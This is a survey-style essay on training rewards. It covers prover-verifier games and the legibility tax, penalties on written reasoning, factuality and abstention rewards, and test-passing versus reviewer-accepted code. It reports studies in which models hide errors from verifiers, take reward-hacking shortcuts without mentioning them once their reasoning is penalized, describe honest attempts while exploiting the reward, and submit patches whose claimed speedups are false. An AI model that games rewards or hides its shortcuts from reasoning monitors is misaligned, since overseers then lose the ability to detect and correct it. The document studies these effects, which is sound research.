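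Any solution that fits the role then earns more than any that doesn't, and among those that fit, more convincing solutions earn more. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if provers can be any function from problems to solutions, the game has an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. In this equilibrium, the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can, so the verifier has to prepare for the best possible attack. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find it.

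The reward that worked best in practice broke the first condition. Every solution with a below-average verifier score received −1, whether or not it fit the prover's role. Every other solution received the amount by which its score exceeded the average, made negative if the solution didn't fit the role. A helpful prover could therefore receive a larger penalty for a correct but unconvincing solution than for an incorrect but mildly convincing one.

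Training worked less well with a reward that put correctness first. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that solutions from the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could distinguish them without learning to check the mathematics. If so, the verifier had the same weakness as a reward model that scores answers by length or tone.

### The legibility tax

To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They compared three provers: the starting prover, one trained only to get the right final answer, and the helpful prover after several rounds of the game. The starting prover had already been lightly fine-tuned on mathematics, including human-written proofs. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 80% for the prover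 trained only on final answers and 60% for the helpful prover.

| Prover | Accuracy | Contractors' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | lowest | reliable |
| Trained for correctness only | about 80% | less accurate and slower |
| Trained for checkability | about 60% | about as good as before training |

The difference of about 20 points between the trained provers is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by making a model's solutions easier to check.

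A reward for the final answer does not depend on how readable the solution is. As training for correctness alone continued, the model's solutions grew longer, used several methods for the same problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, though their answers were still right. Contractors who checked the solutions lost the most accuracy on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking would have been most useful.

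During checkability training, the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds and finished well above the starting model, with equally legible solutions. But its reward also included correctness, and rewarding correctness alone produced a larger gain. The experiment shows that a model can become more accurate while staying legible, but it provides no evidence that the pressure to be legible caused the improvement.

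Kirchner and colleagues saw overoptimization when they rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, as in ordinary RLHF, and not for correctness. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then showed the verifier the solutions that had fooled it. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and with some verifiers it eventually did not collapse within the full 8,000 steps. However, contractors judged the solutions from later rounds no better than those from earlier ones. That comparison is weak evidence because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it gives no reason to expect that solutions a small model scores highly will always be easy for people to check.

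The size of the verifier also mattered. Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between about 0.1% and 1.6% of the prover's computing power. With 0.01%, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were illegible. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused these failures. They also suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

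The game also trains a model to hide errors. In early rounds, the sneaky prover's solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later solutions could be correct except for one error, such as translating a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. Contractors caught most sneaky solutions but did worse as the rounds went on. These results also come from a flawed pilot study. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train models that find mistakes.

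Their estimate of the tax may be too high. They could have stopped correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read, although they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The prover also had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier judged. All the results come from one set of fairly easy problems with standard solutions, so the tax could differ for harder mathematics or for programming.

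### A solver and a separate translator

Kim and Lee first trained one model, the solver, only for correct answers. They then trained a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the final answer. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B.

They also loosened the definition of completeness to require only that the verifier accept solutions with right answers. A model may fail some problems and still write checkable solutions to others. The translator had a sneaky role, as in the original game, but this time its prompt included the true answer so that it could avoid it.

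| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover, trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The ordinary game scored almost 35 points below the solver, while the translator scored 0.1 below. On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but it only means that the final answers match, so the translator could justify an answer with completely different reasoning from the solver's.

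A translator that copies every answer can't lose accuracy, so that match makes the accuracy result nearly automatic. The legibility claim does need evidence, and there is much less of it. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The translated solutions also became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them.

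Such a test should include the solver's mistakes, which make up 43% of its answers. The translator must preserve these too, and its reward gave it little incentive to make them look wrong. It lost points for above-average verifier scores when the solver was wrong, but it lost a fixed 2 points for below-average scores. With four samples per problem and normalized scores, the penalty for an above-average score can't exceed about 1.7. The translator therefore always lost fewer points for a fairly convincing version of a wrong solution than for an unconvincing one.

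Kim and Lee mention another possible cause of the tax, which is that the prover in their version of the ordinary game wrote its proof without reasoning first. They say this could have been a main reason for its low accuracy. Step-by-step work helps the model that writes it as well as the reader. Kirchner and colleagues note that prompting a model to reason before it answers often raises accuracy, and their correctness-only prover shows that the work can help without being readable. A prover that had to write a clean proof immediately would lose this benefit.

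A direct test would let a single prover reason freely and then write a proof, with the verifier judging only the proof. If accuracy stayed near the solver's, the tax would come mostly from the missing reasoning, and developers would not need a second model. Many current models already write their reasoning separately from the answer, and some rewards score only the answer. The helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, scored only the summary that follows the reasoning, to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

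### A reward for reasoning in one language

DeepSeek did apply one readability reward to the reasoning itself. An earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had trained on rule-based rewards for correct answers and a basic format. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the developers added a reward for language consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

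They added this fraction directly to the rest of the reward, so reasoning with 10% of its words in another language lost 0.1 points.

To measure the effect of rewarding language consistency, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, with and without the reward. The model mixed languages more and more as training continued without the reward, but its consistency stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance was comparable in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. The developers accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

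The formula did little harm, but it also required little. It counts words without regard to their meaning, so nonsense written in one language gets a full score. It addresses how well the reasoning reads, and makes it easier to check only where the mixture of languages had prevented a reader from checking it.

GRPO's normalization may explain how even this mild reward could affect correctness. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers to a problem are right and properly formatted, their rewards differ only because of language, and the division enlarges those differences. Training could then favor an answer with 99% of its words in the target language over one with 97% as strongly as it normally favors a right answer over a wrong one. Without the language reward, that problem would have contributed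 nothing to the update. The developers did not test this explanation.

### Training on written reasoning

Developers might also use written reasoning to correct what a model does. Models sometimes take shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, and their reasoning may openly mention this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The report describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

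Over the training run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. The run did not contribute to any production model.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The large drop in telltale words would then greatly overstate the decline in open cheating, and cheating as a whole would have risen.

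In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change in wording. Shortcuts may have increased simply because training reinforces whatever earns the reward.

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows why changing the text need not change the conduct. Suppose a shortcut earns $r_s$, an honest attempt earns $r_h$ on average, and mentioning a shortcut costs $p$. The odds of a silent shortcut over an honest attempt are then

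$$\frac{\pi(\text{silent shortcut})}{\pi(\text{honest})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{silent shortcut})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{honest})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_s-r_h}{\beta}\right).$$

The penalty $p$ does not appear. It makes open shortcuts less likely but gives the model no reason to prefer honest work to a silent shortcut. In this invented example, the higher reward multiplies the weight of every shortcut by five, and the penalty divides the weight of the open ones by five:

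| Behaviour | Before training | After training, no penalty | After training, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 60% | 23% | 52% |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 36% | 69% | 31% |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 4% | 8% | 17% |

The penalty helps somewhat here, holding shortcuts to 48% instead of 77%. But over a third of them are now silent, compared with a tenth before, so anyone who relies on the reasoning to find them will miss more. With twice as much optimization, silent shortcuts alone would make up 51% of the model's behaviour, because they have the highest reward. A penalty for shortcuts found in the solutions themselves would lower the reward for both silent and openly stated shortcuts.

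The calculation assumes that the model can take a shortcut without writing about it. If it needed the written steps to find the shortcut, penalizing those steps would also prevent some of the cheating. This protection is probably getting weaker. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), both base models that predict text better and models with certain architectural changes can do more without written reasoning.

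A model's reasoning can also misrepresent what it does when training doesn't penalize mentioning shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a KL penalty to a training run in which models learned to exploit the reward. The models still learned the exploit, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the KL penalty is summed over every token, so a model incurs little penalty if its long reasoning sounds like the original model and only the short passage with the exploit differs.

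Rewards on reasoning can work better if they depend on how the reasoning relates to the output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that reduces a reader's uncertainty about the model's output. The method needs no labels and no monitor that searches for forbidden content. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three, and the reasoning became more consistent with the output.

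Such reasoning can still leave out what a reader most needs to know. For example, a model might plan to submit a program with the expected test results written into it. The model could describe the program line by line, and so predict its output perfectly, without mentioning that the program does not solve the problem. A reader would then have to spot the shortcut in the code.

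## Factual accuracy and stated confidence in long answers

Most of the experiments so far scored each answer as right or wrong. A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of statements, and training can change how many are true, how many are false and how sure the model sounds about them.

### Counting true and false claims

Two common scoring methods, FActScore and the later VeriScore, work in similar steps. A language model splits an answer into short factual claims, a search finds evidence for each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. If the evidence supports $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims, the answer's precision is $P=S/T$.

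Coverage is harder to measure. Ideally it would be the share of all relevant true facts that the answer includes, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, but nobody has a complete list of those facts. Testers therefore often set a target number of claims, $K$, and combine precision with progress towards the target. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the usual formulas:

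$$R_K=\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}.$$

Here is how they score two invented answers to the same question:

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Precision | $F_1@10$ | $F_1@20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Long | 24 | 6 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The long answer has 15 more true claims and 5 more false ones. If raters prefer it for its detail, training on their choices will raise the number of facts and lower precision. Which answer gets the higher combined score depends on $K$.

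$F_1@K$ can also reward guessing. Below the target, it equals $2S/(T+K)$, so an extra claim raises the expected score if its probability of being true exceeds $S/(T+K)$. For the short answer with $K=20$, this threshold is only 30%.

None of these measures checks whether a claim is relevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. An unsupported claim may still be true if the search missed the evidence.

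### Preference training and false claims

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this problem, found that standard preference training often produced more false claims because longer, more detailed answers earned higher rewards. Training on more accurate answers didn't necessarily help. In a pilot study, the researchers trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies, using either its own answers or answers it had written with access to retrieved documents. The answers written with retrieval had a precision of 55.4%, but training on them made the model worse at writing without the documents.

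| Training | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Imitating its own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating answers with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its more precise answers over its less precise ones | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, answers with retrieval over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Lin, Gao and colleagues suggest that the retrieved answers contained facts the model didn't know, so the model learned to make claims it lacked the knowledge to get right. The more successful DPO pairs follow a method by Tian and colleagues, who used FActScore to rank a model's own answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues point out that this earlier work did not examine how the method affects instruction following.

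FLAME first identifies the requests that need factual answers. For those requests, the model is trained to imitate its own answers instead of human ones, and DPO uses additional pairs ranked by precision. With Llama-2 70B, FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than standard training, and a judge model preferred its answers 51.2% of the time, so helpfulness did not seem to suffer. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment, factuality also improved, but the win rate was only 37.7%. They had to replace the original reward models and judge, which may explain part of the difference.

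In a more recent experiment, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) optimized subjective quality directly by training Qwen3-8B with a judge model's rating of overall quality as the reward. The share of unsupported claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, while the share of wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 58.4%. The AlpacaEval score barely changed, so the experiment doesn't show how a large gain in preference would affect accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

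*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B. QwQ-32B made more supported claims per answer (27.3 against 21.9), but a smaller share of its claims were supported (38.3% against 51.4%). GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred QwQ-32B's answers 68% of the time. The models differ in too many ways to attribute these results to any one part of their training.

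### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then designed a reward with a separate term for each quality they wanted:

$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,b.$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail, and $b$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

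The weights determine which of the two invented answers scores higher. With $\lambda=0.01$ and no relevance term, the short answer scores 0.84 and the long one 0.81. With $\lambda=0.1$, the short answer scores 1.05 and the long one 1.10. Even with no detail term, the long answer can score higher if $\mu=0.1$ and the judge approves only that answer.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward. These are averages over six benchmarks, with win rates against the original model:

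| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

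The model with the best precision was also the least helpful. It had learned to add true but largely irrelevant general statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term lowered precision slightly but raised the win rate above 50%. Including a small amount of subjective quality in the reward therefore prevented the model from exploiting the factual measure.

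DPO on pairs ranked by precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The answers in each pair had similar lengths, so a preference for short answers is unlikely to explain the loss of helpfulness.

Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the large gains from the combined reward. In their rerun, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual requests, while the number of supported claims fell. This is weak evidence against the method, because they trained for only a tenth as many steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. Their broader comparison is more worrying because they trained the same Llama model with five factuality methods, including this one and FLAME, and found almost no significant improvement on four common tests over the model before this training. Two of the methods, including the combined reward, lowered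 accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 18 and 25 points.

### A reward for answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and scores it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Both invented answers would score 0 because each has at least one false claim.

Adding a fact never raises this reward. If every claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and one with 30 claims has a 21% chance. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure to make fewer claims. All error-free answers earn the same reward, so at the RLHF optimum their probabilities relative to one another are the same as in the original model. An accurate, detailed answer doesn't become less likely relative to an accurate, brief one, although detailed answers pass the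 check less often. When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers.

With a suitable penalty, the results for Qwen3-8B were much better:

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO for precision | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
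| RL with VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL with the binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On biographies, the model's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in wrong claims.

Two details of the setup make the comparison less decisive. The VeriScore run apparently had no relevance term, so its drop in helpfulness matches what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw when they rewarded precision alone. The researchers also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, which helped protect those scores. In addition, the binary reward penalizes only contradictions, so a false claim can pass if no retrieved document mentions the subject.

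### Confidence before and after training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Confidence can mean either the probability the model assigns to an answer or the certainty expressed in its wording. These can differ. For example, a model may assign similar probabilities to two dates and still state one of them without hedging.

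Preference training can directly affect how confidently a model words its answers. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, which suggests that the raters whose judgments trained them also favoured confident answers. Preference training can also change the model's underlying probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a 2023 OpenAI figure showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

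Even without the influence of raters' taste, rewarding correctness can produce that change. Suppose a model choosing between A and B gives A a 70% probability on a certain kind of question, and A is right 70% of the time. If the model can't tell which of these questions are the exceptions, a reward of 1 for correct answers averages 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of A by $e^4$, or about 55, which raises its probability to 99%. A is still right only 70% of the time, so a verifier can damage calibration as much as a reward model can.

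### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models also encourages them to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so it should always answer. With a penalty of $L$ points for each error, answering pays only if

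$$p-L(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets 46 right and 54 wrong on average. If it abstains when it doesn't know, it gets 40 right and none wrong. Guessing gives higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores −8 and abstaining scores 40.

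Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the instructions asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

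The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the reported scores with and without a penalty for errors.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, safeguard | Wrong, safeguard |
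|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard prevented many more wrong answers than right ones, but it still lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose models by accuracy alone would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Under such rules, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. Without it, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, even though the instructions explained the penalty, so they would have done better by never answering.

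This experiment is about how people evaluate models and doesn't measure how strongly benchmark scores influence training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) more directly creates the same incentive to guess, because the usual verifier gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. So training on a checkable target can make a model less truthful when it lacks the answer.

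### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Developers can change this incentive by changing the rewards. Answering has a higher average reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above the value in the last column.

| Scoring rule | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answer if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One-point penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
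| Three-point penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| Binary retrieval-checked reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

Under the last rule, abstaining always earns full marks, so only the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original, keeps it answering at all. The penalty was enough in Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiment. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", the trained Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's short factual questions. It had become more selective about when it answered, since wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. It had also kept its knowledge, since its accuracy when required to answer every question was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

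KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, was less stable. It combines the rewards in the table with others for format and factual reasoning. In runs that used the published code's learning rate, or skipped an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, the model ended up refusing almost everything. A run with that initial round and different settings had a refusal rate of 0.2% near the end of training.

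KnowRL's released model abstains on most SimpleQA questions. Its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the score counts only attempted questions, so refusals raise it automatically. Abstaining so often may still be reasonable, because under KnowRL's rule a model that is right 2% of the time would average −0.94 points by answering and 1 point by abstaining. Judging such a model requires knowing both how many right answers it lost and how many errors it avoided by abstaining.

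### Recalling more facts

Reinforcement learning can also help a model recall facts it already holds. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), using PopQA questions that Qwen3-8B-Instruct had failed to answer in three attempts. They trained the model on facts that seemed absent from pretraining text and tested it on facts common there. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so the training questions couldn't supply the test answers.

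Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it to only 0.96%, so a few lucky guesses on a second try can't explain the gain. Most of the gain came from repeatedly sampling answers from the current model. The same algorithm reached only 3.4% when it reused answers from the original model throughout. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, with new samples for every batch, reached 9.6%.

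Reasoning before answering seems to elicit knowledge the model already has. For example, a model can find a code in a medical coding system by first recalling which chapter contains it. On a test of such codes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning. When both models were prompted to work through the hierarchy of codes, the gap shrank to 7.5 points.

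On long answers, the same two models ranked in the opposite order. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured precision of 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and R1 also made fewer supported claims. They suspect that training focused on mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy. Better recall helps when a question asks for a particular fact, but the precision of a long answer also depends on whether the model leaves out facts it can't recall.

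## Code that passes tests and code that reviewers accept

Programming allows the most direct comparison of subjective quality and checkable correctness, because researchers can score the same code on both. A test suite runs the code and checks what it does. A reviewer reads it and also considers readability, documentation, scope and fit with the rest of the project. In open-source software, a contributor usually submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer responsible for the project decides whether to merge it.

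### Taste and untested correctness

A reviewer may reject code that passes its tests because they found an error the tests missed, because they just want the code written differently, or for a reason that falls between the two.

| Objection | What it concerns | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on an input that the tests don't try | correctness | another test |
| Breaks another part of the project | correctness | the full test suite |
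| Lets an attacker in | correctness | a simulated attack |
| Relies on an assumption that may stop being true | risk of later errors | future changes to the code |
| Edits files unrelated to the task | risk of later errors | partly a limit on the files changed |
| Unclear names, long lines, unusual comment format | taste or local convention | the project's style guide, if it has one |

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a patch that relies on an assumption that may stop being true. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells coding agents. One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is identical, but the maintainer's criteria reject the patch.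 It assumes that `LOG_WARNING` also writes to the error stream, and if someone later changed that, the first line of a warning would go to a different place from the rest.

The maintainers who wrote the benchmark's tasks divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers such as style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Besides correctness, blockers can cover scope or, as with `LOG_WARNING`, how the code is organized.

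### The same patches scored both ways

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with reviewers' judgments on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and checked its code with hidden tests written by the projects' developers. The agent passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, including four that had passed all the tests, and judged none ready to merge.

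| Problem | 4 patches that passed | 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other code-quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Most complaints about the four passing patches were not about what the code did, though one patch had a functional fault that the tests missed. METR estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, for tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and four patches are too few for reliable percentages.

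METR (2026) then recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues, without being told who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so reviewers' decisions vary a good deal even on code that a colleague once approved.

On average, the models' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test score. The merge rate and test score imply that maintainers accepted somewhat under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. After METR adjusted for the 68% baseline, the gap was 24.2 points. It ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so it also depends on the project and its reviewers.

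The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

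Tests can also be stricter than reviewers. OpenAI notes that tests taken from a pull request may check for one particular change and reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's data. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found valid patches for only one issue. Nearly all the disagreement therefore came from reviewers rejecting patches that the tests accepted.

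Newer models write code that does better on both standards. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared 13 models and found a correlation of 0.90 between their success on recent programming contests and a judge model's ratings of their code's readability and maintainability. But this correlation comes from comparing strong models with weak ones, while training compares one model's answers to the same prompt. METR's small 2025 sample suggests the link is much weaker there, since passing and failing patches had similar rates of formatting and documentation problems.

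### Accepted code that doesn't do what it claims

Reviewers also merge code that doesn't work as described. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Maintainers had merged 57% of the ones they had decided on. The researchers reran 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered less than claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

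Speed is hard to judge by reading code, and maintainers seem to have relied partly on the agent's reputation. Their acceptance rate rose with the agent's track record in the project, from 31–37% to 70%, while fixes that came with tests were no more likely to be merged. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of rejections, so a reward model trained on these decisions would have trouble learning which patches work.

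Reviewers' decisions still had some relation to whether a fix worked. Qi and colleagues also reran 23 rejected fixes and could reproduce the claimed gain in only 6. The comparison with merged fixes is loose because the researchers selected and tested the two groups differently.

Most accepted agent code seems to survive about as well as human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and those by Cognition's Devin about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. But projects revert a change only when someone notices a problem, and a fix that fails to speed anything up may go unnoticed.

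### Asking for better style

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, a study first released as *Vibe Checker*, measured what happens to function when a prompt also asks for a particular style. They wrote 30 instructions that a program can check, such as a maximum line length, a docstring format or a limit on the number of branches in a function. They then added up to five of these to each problem in two programming benchmarks and tested 31 models. If $S_0$ is the pass rate without extra instructions and $S_k$ the rate with $k$ of them, the functional regression is

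$$FR_k=\frac{S_0-S_k}{S_0}.$$

On everyday programming tasks, five instructions in one prompt lowered the pass rate by an average of 5.8% of its original value. When users added the instructions one at a time and the model revised its code after each, the loss was 9.3%. For a model that starts at 50%, these are drops of about 3 and 5 percentage points. Results varied widely between models, as these changes with five instructions show:

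| Model | Everyday tasks, one prompt | Everyday tasks, step by step | Contest problems, one prompt | Contest problems, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | +2.1% | −3.8% | −9.0% | −2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.4% | −5.0% | −2.5% | −2.2% |
| GPT-5 | −1.9% | −5.5% | −6.8% | −9.0% |
| o4-mini | −9.6% | −8.1% | −12.3% | −15.9% |

These losses probably overstate the effect of ordinary style requests, because Zhong and colleagues removed instructions that a test model followed over 90% of the time with no loss of function. They warn that one instruction, to replace Python's usual file functions with a newer library, can make tests fail because the tests imitate the old functions. That instruction was rare in the benchmark, so it can't explain much of the average loss.

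Revising the code step by step usually led to better compliance with the instructions than asking for everything at once. But each revision can also break working code, which may explain why functionality suffered more on everyday tasks.

General requests for quality had little effect in Kadam's experiments. When four models got one attempt per problem, telling them to write better code made their code 9 to 14% longer, with more maintainability issues per thousand lines. Judge models' ratings barely changed.

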